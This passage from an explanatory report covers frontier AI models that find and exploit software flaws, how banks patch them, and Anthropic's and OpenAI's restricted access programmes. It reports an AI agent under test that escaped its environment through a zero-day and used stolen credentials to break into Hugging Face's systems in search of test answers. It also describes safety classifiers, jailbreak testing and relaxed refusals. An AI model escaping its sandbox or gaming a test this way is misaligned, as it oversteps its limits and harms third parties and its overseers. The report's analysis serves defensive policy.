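# AI for cyber defence in banks: national capability, access to frontier models and the risks of dependence

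## How AI finds flaws in software, and why banks are slow to repair them

Banks run on software, and any large program contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use to get into a system, read its data or stop it working. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch, because the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet repaired it.

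Until spring 2026, finding serious vulnerabilities was slow work for a small number of specialists. On 7 April that year, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and link the steps of an attack together with little human help. GPT-5.5, which its US rival OpenAI released a few weeks later, did about as well on several of the same tests. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Banks want to use such models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. But the strongest models belong to a few US companies, which decide who may use them and answer to the US government, so a bank that builds its defences on one depends on those companies and that government for access.

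Once a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair and install the repair on every machine that runs the software. AI has sped up these steps much less than it has sped up finding flaws. For banks, installation is the hard part, mostly for good reasons.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose an open-source library (free code that anyone may read and reuse) has a flaw in the part that handles incoming messages, and several hundred banks run the library somewhere in their payment systems.

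An AI model can read a whole software library at once and trace data from where it enters to where it does harm, even when the data passes between two programs, where conventional scanning tools lose track of it. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine UK government organisations used frontier models to look for flaws in their own published code. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model's use. One finding was a flaw that would have let an outsider run code on the automation behind an important government service by posting a comment in the right format.

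The next step is validation, which means checking whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker can reach it and how much harm it could do. AI helps less at this stage. Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried several methods on a copy of their own research platform. According to the institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but it also took up the most human time overall. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported, some were deliberate compromises by the engineers, and others were harmless because of a protection elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. The institute's most experienced people had to sort them out. An attacker has less of this work to do, because a false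 lead wastes only some tokens and the attacker doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong repair.

Once the finder is sure, they customarily tell the library's maintainers privately and keep quiet while the maintainers write a patch, though no law requires this. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes the practice in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). For the more severe flaws, the silence often lasts as long as 90 days. The practice works if nobody else finds the same flaw in the meantime, which was reasonably likely when few people could, but seems less likely when many people can put the same question to similar models.

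Then the maintainers publish the patch, which helps attackers because anyone can compare the new version of the library with the old one to see where the flaw was. Turning that information into a working exploit used to take skill and time, so banks had some weeks to install the new version. The ESRB considers that current models can work backwards from a patch consistently and very fast, and that the newest ones reportedly complete the whole sequence in much less than a day. It warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank needs longer to test and install a repair than an attacker needs to work out what it fixes.

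The ESRB takes that speed from reports and gives no measurements of its own. The ExploitGym benchmark measures how often AI agents succeed, though not how quickly. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, is given evidence of a known vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, in 15. The best model failed about five times in six, but that is little comfort when software makers publish hundreds of patches at once, because an attacker can choose among the exploits that work.

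Organisations were already struggling with the last step, installing the repairs, before these advances in AI. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency had listed as critical, down from 38% a year earlier. Exploited vulnerabilities became the most common way into systems for the first time, accounting for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen credentials.

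### Why a bank cannot just install the patch

Banks process payments at all hours, and their rules for managing changes, many of them set by regulators, require them to assess and test a new version of software before installing it on a critical system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed machines around the world, and the ESRB puts the cost to the 500 largest US companies alone at more than $5 billion. Testing is meant to prevent such accidents, so a bank that tests less in order to patch faster accepts a higher risk of one.

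Banks' systems are also hard to repair. A modern banking app may sit on top of decades-old programs that are hard to secure because their designers did not have today's attackers in mind. Changing one part of such a system can break another. Much of the code also does not belong to the bank. If a flaw is in a supplier's product, the bank has to wait for the supplier, who may be slower to adopt AI than the people looking for the flaw. If it is in an open-source component, the maintainers may not have the capacity to keep up with the reports they receive.

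Banks use much the same technology, so a flaw in one common library exposes many of them at once and can threaten financial stability. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has set technology-risk rules for financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB doubts that these registers go deep enough to cover the suppliers' own suppliers and the underlying open-source code.

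When banks have more flaws than they can repair at once, they rank them by severity, by how likely somebody is to exploit them and by what that would do to the affected system. They repair the most urgent first and leave the rest for later, which works as long as few flaws are urgent. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, BIS Bulletin 129) counts the critical vulnerabilities entered in the public US database, meaning those with a severity score of nine or more out of ten. There were about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day between 1 April and mid-May 2026. The increase gives banks more flaws to deal with whatever its cause, though the paper points out that it also reflects growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws, so AI does not account for all of it.

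Delaying repairs to minor flaws has also become riskier, because models are good at combining small weaknesses into a serious one. On the AI Security Institute's platform, a model used less than £150 in tokens to link five separate steps into an attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it.

Supervisors have mostly responded by asking banks to meet existing rules faster. Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities agree on the need for quicker patching and better recovery but have set few new requirements specific to AI. They also cite an argument from the Institute of International Finance, an industry body, that banks should patch outside their usual maintenance windows and that everyone should treat planned downtime as a sign of responsible practice. That would help, but customers and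 supervisors would have to accept more interruptions, and the burden would fall more heavily on small banks, which pay many of the same fixed costs for tools and staff as large ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours, which is a very demanding target for a core banking system.

### What attackers and defenders stand to gain

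Whether making flaws easier to find makes banks safer depends on who is looking for them and what they stand to gain. Aldasoro and colleagues identify several kinds of attacker: states seeking intelligence or disruption, criminal groups seeking money, companies spying on competitors, and individuals seeking profit, notoriety or to advance a cause. Any of them needs only one way in, while a bank has to protect every system all the time. A tool that makes the search easier for both sides can therefore still favour the attacker, even if the bank adopts it on the same day.

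They also estimate that a full attack takes about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000–10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on several other frontier models and as little as $50–100 on the cheapest. These are prices for an attempt, and a weak model can use the same number of tokens without succeeding, so the lowest figure is a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack. Still, the price of any given level of ability has been falling, and people who could not previously have afforded the expertise can now afford to try.

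The Bulletin also considers the defenders' own incentives. A bank that searches a shared library for flaws pays for the whole search, while every other user of the library benefits from the repair. Left to themselves, firms will therefore tend to search and report less than would be good for the system. Economists call this an externality, and Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that somebody should coordinate the scanning and the sharing of results.

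Defenders have some advantages too. An intrusion gives a model quick feedback at each step, which is part of why models have become good at it, and defenders can use the same feedback to look for the same routes. They can also act first if they get the models first, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI set up restricted access programmes. Over a longer period, the ESRB expects defence to gain the advantage, as it has after earlier changes in technology. Much depends on whether the stock of flaws runs down, which nobody knows. Careful owners will end up with better software if each generation of models finds most of the flaws that remain. But new models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, in which case the repairs never stop and an organisation that repairs slowly is always behind.

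### Tests of attack

Most measurements of AI's cybersecurity abilities come from tests of how well models can attack, and the AI Security Institute has produced many of the best known. In its simpler exercises, a model has to find a single planted weakness. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks, where a model has to plan, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

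| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Models of late 2025 | 34% of the range on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
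| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The 34% figure comes from the ESRB. The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview improved between the two versions without a new model release.

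The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The models started with access to the network, there were no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but said it could not tell how well the model would do against a well-defended network.

Zero Energy partly addressed that. It had proper security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no way in planted by its builders. The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to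 the fastest run.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching or responding, and that the network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. It also reports that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can work their way through a hardened network without help, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside, and it does not show whether they would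 have escaped notice.

Models score lower on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

At least once, an AI agent has also broken into a real company's systems during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally, with safeguards relaxed, when the agent being tested tried to find the answers. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it used a zero-day to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to run code on that company's live systems. Hugging Face then used AI to go through more than 17,000 logged events in hours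 instead of days. The incident shows that these abilities can work outside a purpose-built test network, though a single case can't show how often they would.

In early November the NCSC was still saying that exploitation had not risen to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses were new, and the criminals often used cheap models that anyone can download. This gives banks a reason to prioritise installing the patches they already have.

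### Evidence from defence

The first evidence that AI helps defenders came from competitions and individual discoveries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The finalists' systems, working without human help, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task. The contest measured repair as well as discovery, which many later tests have not. In July 2025, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program inside a vast number of apps. Attackers already knew about the flaw and seemed ready to use it.

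By 2026 the effect was visible in ordinary software. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. In October, according to a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which much of the internet runs, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These fixes benefit anyone who installs them, but for a bank that cannot do so quickly, each one adds to the backlog and gives attackers a clue about a flaw the bank has not yet repaired.

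The two British exercises come closer to what a bank would do. In the government trial, the teams repaired every critical weakness they found and saw no sign that anyone had exploited one. But they worked only on code that was already public, and the account includes no estimate of what the same people would have found in a month without the models. The AI Security Institute's two-week exercise used a copy of a private cloud system, with no real data or users. It also tested monitoring, and a basic commercial alert system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to take over credentials. The lack of defenders in the big ranges may therefore matter a great deal for banks with good monitoring, but hardly at all for others.

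None of these tests took place in a working bank. Judging whether AI improves a bank's defence would require knowing how long a repair takes to reach its critical systems, how many outages faster patching causes and whether fewer attackers get in. Neither the ranges nor the trials measured any of these. The ESRB says that data on real-world use are limited.

The government trial offers some evidence on how much the choice of model matters. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that, in a well-designed process, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well, and that the best findings still depended heavily on human experts. This result applies to finding flaws in public code, not to writing exploits, where the gap between models is much wider. If the result also holds inside banks, a bank without access to the strongest model loses less than the attack tests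 suggest.

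## Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI run restricted access programmes for their strongest cybersecurity models, in which only approved organisations may use a model, or may use it with fewer safeguards against misuse. In spring 2026, Anthropic chose a few dozen organisations to receive a model it did not plan to release. OpenAI put its model on general sale with the safeguards on, and invited security professionals to apply to have some of them relaxed. By October, both companies had access tiers, application forms and identity checks.

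### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most of the others were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, and the chip and network-equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source software. JPMorganChase was the only bank. Its security chief, Pat Opet, promised "a rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed, according to ASIS International. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to the model to scan their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

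Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits are a discount on Anthropic's own product, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. After using them up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In return, partners were to use the model for defence, including looking for flaws, testing finished programs without their source code, and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They were to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to run the work.

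On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme's original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This brought the total to roughly 200, although some headlines gave it as 150. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on.

Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Project Glasswing, so the membership is known only from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, joined. Bellan's news summary, *Anthropic expands AI-powered cybersecurity program Project Glasswing to 150 organizations*, lists Swift, the network that carries payment messages between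 banks. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the countries involved were all friendly to the United States and included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. ENISA's membership did not give European banks access to Claude Mythos.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI checks who a user is and what the work is for, then relaxes the model's refusals. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version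 for penetration testing and similar work.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the standard model declined or offered only a harmless version checker. The approved version wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked for the exploit to run against a live address, the approved version also declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local service.

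Later in the year OpenAI built Daybreak, a larger product that combined these models with its coding agent, Codex, to find and repair flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated. OpenAI then put a fuller GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited release and started a scheme for security companies to build GPT-5.5 into their products, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research and testing, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red.

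### A stronger model or fewer refusals

Training determines what a model can do. Whether the model will do it for a particular user depends on its tendency to refuse, which also comes from training, and on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor traffic and block or divert requests that look dangerous. A developer can therefore restrict a model by withholding it altogether, or by selling it with the refusals and classifiers in place and removing them for approved customers.

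Anthropic moved from the first method to the second in June, when it launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two products share one underlying model. When the classifiers flag a Fable 5 user's request as related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. Fewer than 5% of sessions set off the classifiers, and in the rest the two products perform about equally well. The 5% figure covers all Fable 5 use, so a bank's security team would set off the classifiers far more often.

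The classifiers are very important in this arrangement because anyone who gets past them has access to the restricted model. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

A model can be permitted to do more cyber work without necessarily being better at it. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to accept more requests, but did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be both more permissive and more capable, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for each. One internal test measured how often a model would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login.

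| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters, but this made almost no difference for these requests because the refusals came from the model itself. The differences on tests of skill were small. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up, and also scored higher on a harder exploit test under its standard limits.

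Exclusion from these programmes matters most to a bank when the work requires an exploit. Banks can mostly use the ordinary models to check code for mistakes and draft repairs. But proving that a suspected flaw is real often means attacking it, and this validation already takes more expert time than any other stage. If a model refuses to help, the bank has to give the work to experts it is short of.

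### Choosing the users

The developers decide which organisations get access. For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could be catastrophic if attacked, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A global bank or a payment network can meet such criteria, but a regional bank running the same open-source libraries probably can't, although its customers depend on it just as much.

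Organisations that wanted Mythos Preview at first had no application form. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI's process was more orderly from the start, but its criteria also leave room for judgement. They include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely.

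Anthropic also consulted the US government on both the June expansion and later access to Mythos 5. An executive order in June told federal agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered" frontier models. Developers could then volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which would give the government access before any bank. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) sees in this a growing and potentially troublesome link between AI developers and US national security agencies. Later in June the government went much further and temporarily cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

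A bank left outside still has several options:

- It can use the general models for code review and patching. Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. It now runs on Mythos 5.2.
- It can buy the ability indirectly. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists suppliers such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare that use its cyber models in their products or services. Anthropic opened a similar route in August, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.
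- It can install the repairs that members' discoveries produce in shared software.

The second route suits a bank with a small security team, but it adds a supplier between the bank and the model. The bank also sees only the results that the supplier passes on.

### Does restriction give defenders a head start?

The argument for restricting access is that people who maintain important software can use a powerful model to repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Some of Mythos Preview's early finds support this. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. By June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs to shared software also protect banks that never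 had access to the model.

Anthropic expected the advantage to be short-lived. In June it wrote that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. One comparable model, GPT-5.5, had already come out, with safeguards, roughly two weeks after Glasswing began.

A head start also helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws during it. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned jointly that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, CyberScoop reported. The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws discovered. Judging the head start would require knowing how many of those flaws had a patch, and how many users had installed it, before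 attackers could find the flaws independently. Restricting access also could not prevent the attacks that British officials saw rising in the autumn, which used old weaknesses and often cheap, downloadable models.

The benefit is also uneven, because nobody else will search a bank's private code on its behalf. JPMorganChase could start on its own code in April with a model that its competitors could not buy. Excluded banks benefited from repairs to shared software such as Linux and FFmpeg, but had to examine their payment systems with a weaker model or one that refused part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models generally, so even some organisations with accounts were being delayed.

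The developers accept much of this. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it blamed the delay on the difficulty of building safeguards that are both strong and precise. OpenAI argues for getting these models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use AI at scale, and expects to widen access as its checks on identity and misuse improve. Neither reply really addresses the complaint that a private company is deciding whose systems are critical. Anthropic's idea of an independent body would at least partly address it, but by October the company was still handling applications itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government power to block dangerous releases, which is different from the power to decide which banks get a model once it exists.

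### Warnings as marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good it is. Free credits attract users who may pay later, and scarcity makes access look valuable. Anthropic had a great deal at stake commercially when it expanded Project Glasswing in June. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, after a $65 billion funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November that it was holding models back, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

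The warnings may still be true. Tests by the AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, confirmed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts how an error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a blog post predicting that models would soon outpace defenders. The leak is weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though, because the post was written to be published.

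In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responds to doubts about the company's motives by saying that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. Amodei also acknowledges that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and argues that this pressure leads other companies to copy them. A warning can therefore be both honest and good for business. The outside tests support what Anthropic said about its model's ability to attack, but they don't establish whether Glasswing was the best response, which banks have more reason to care about.

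### Terms for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Mythos 5.2 is now Anthropic's strongest model for security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. OpenAI's current equivalent is GPT-6.2 Astra, with a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, above it.

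| Approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with many cyber requests diverted to weaker models | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| First tier | Defense Access: Mythos 5.2 for incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on some older models, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
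| Second tier | Red Team Access: adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Highest | Specialized Access: adds the riskiest tests of critical systems, for up to 25 people | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |

Most banks applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would start with Defense Access. They must prove their identity, describe the work and confirm certain security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a bank needs an in-house team that tests its systems by attacking them, and must provide evidence of the team's skill and of its wider security programme. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but is running late because of demand. A bank that relies on outside testers can't apply on their behalf. The testing firm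 must apply itself and get a further approval before it can serve clients.

Specialized Access covers work on systems such as "interbank transfer infrastructure", but running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a bank. The bank also has to show what it can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, with no target date. The US government would therefore assess a foreign payment operator seeking this tier, the highest, alongside Anthropic.

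Approved banks can still lose access. If a bank exceeds its seat limit in either of the upper tiers, where each administrator takes up a seat, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some organisations have exemptions. A version that stores the data on the customer's own systems is forthcoming. Until it is available, banks that buy their AI through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, can use the programme only if they already have an exemption.

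OpenAI's terms are similarly strict. Buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and approved users may still have requests refused. They are also not allowed to pass their access on to customers. The Daybreak tiers on Bedrock currently offer only models from the older GPT-5.6 generation. OpenAI will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, nine months after introducing it, so a bank that built its tests around that model will have to move them to another.

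A developer can also delay its next model. Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Amodei's November essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In June, it had judged its classifiers good enough to release Fable 5, about a week after writing that safeguards of the necessary strength did not yet exist. Current models remain on sale, and because the pause applies to general release, vetted customers might still receive new models first. The gap between approved and excluded banks would then grow until Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers and ends the pause.

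## Large US banks: scanning, repair and cost

Several of the largest US banks had access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement on 7 April 2026, when most of their competitors could not apply for it. By May they were repairing flaws the model had found, and by December some of their chief executives were complaining about the cost. The banks have published very little about this, so most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

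### Which banks had access

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named as a partner. Other banks confirmed their access over the next fortnight, mostly on their quarterly earnings calls. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs told analysts "We have the model", and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said his bank was "permissioned on" it, according to Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said his bank had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

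The evidence that Bank of America and Citigroup had access to the model is weaker. One unnamed source told Sims and colleagues that Bank of America had been in Project Glasswing from the start, and another said Citigroup was using the model for internal tests. Neither bank confirmed this in the news report. In June Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the US House committee that oversees banks, wrote to six bank chiefs that five of the banks, including these two, had "all indicated" they had access, but her letter (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026) cites the same news report.

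| Bank | Had Mythos Preview | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | From 7 April | Anthropic's announcement |
| Bank of America | From the start | Unnamed source |
| Goldman Sachs | By 13 April | Its chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | By 15 April | Its chief executive |
| BNY | By 16 April | Its chief executive |
| Citigroup | By mid-April | Unnamed sources |

Wells Fargo was the sixth bank to receive the letter, but Waters did not list it as having access. All the banks in the table, and US Bank, are also on OpenAI's list of organisations that had signed up to support its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, though signing up doesn't show how much a bank used the models.

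### What the scans found

In public, the banks described their work in general terms. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 14 April that the bank was testing Mythos and that AI had made security harder, according to CIO Dive (2026). Pick said Morgan Stanley was looking at "different places inside of infrastructure". The banks did not say how many flaws they had found, how severe the flaws were or which systems they had scanned.

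In Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), an anonymous source with knowledge of the findings said Mythos was uncovering "several hundred to thousands" of vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity. It isn't clear whether that range describes one bank or all of them, or whether engineers had removed false alarms. An anonymous source at a major bank said the model was especially good at finding flaws in proprietary and open-source code, which put pressure on banks to replace software nearing the end of its maker's support.

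Low severity ratings can understate the risk. Several of Reuters' sources said the model was expert at combining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, as it had done in tests outside banking. Banks were therefore fixing some flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks, and two people said the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often. A senior bank regulator, also unnamed, said the model was as powerful as anticipated. Anthropic declined to comment on the findings.

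A bank also has to prepare before it can use the model to look for flaws. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, another Glasswing partner, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use it before looking for any. They had to build a harness, meaning the tools, workflows and checks that make a model usable for a particular job. A bank's harness also has to fit its own systems and its rules for changing them.

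Dimon said at an Anthropic event on 5 May that JPMorgan could probably deal with the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. On the same panel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to 12 months behind, and said defenders had roughly that long to fix what Mythos had found. If both were right, JPMorgan, the bank with the earliest confirmed access, would finish near the 12-month end of the range for Chinese models, and well after other AI companies had caught up. A US government order also stopped the work in June, until US banks regained access late that month.

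JPMorganChase's technologists had already warned in April, in *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), that the pace of repair was "often exceeding an organization's capacity for change". Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said much the same in July, calling the models a big change in the amount of work and in how fast banks have to do it, according to Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026). These statements support the anonymous accounts of the workload, but they don't show how many flaws the banks have repaired or whether fewer attackers are getting in.

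### The meeting of 7 April

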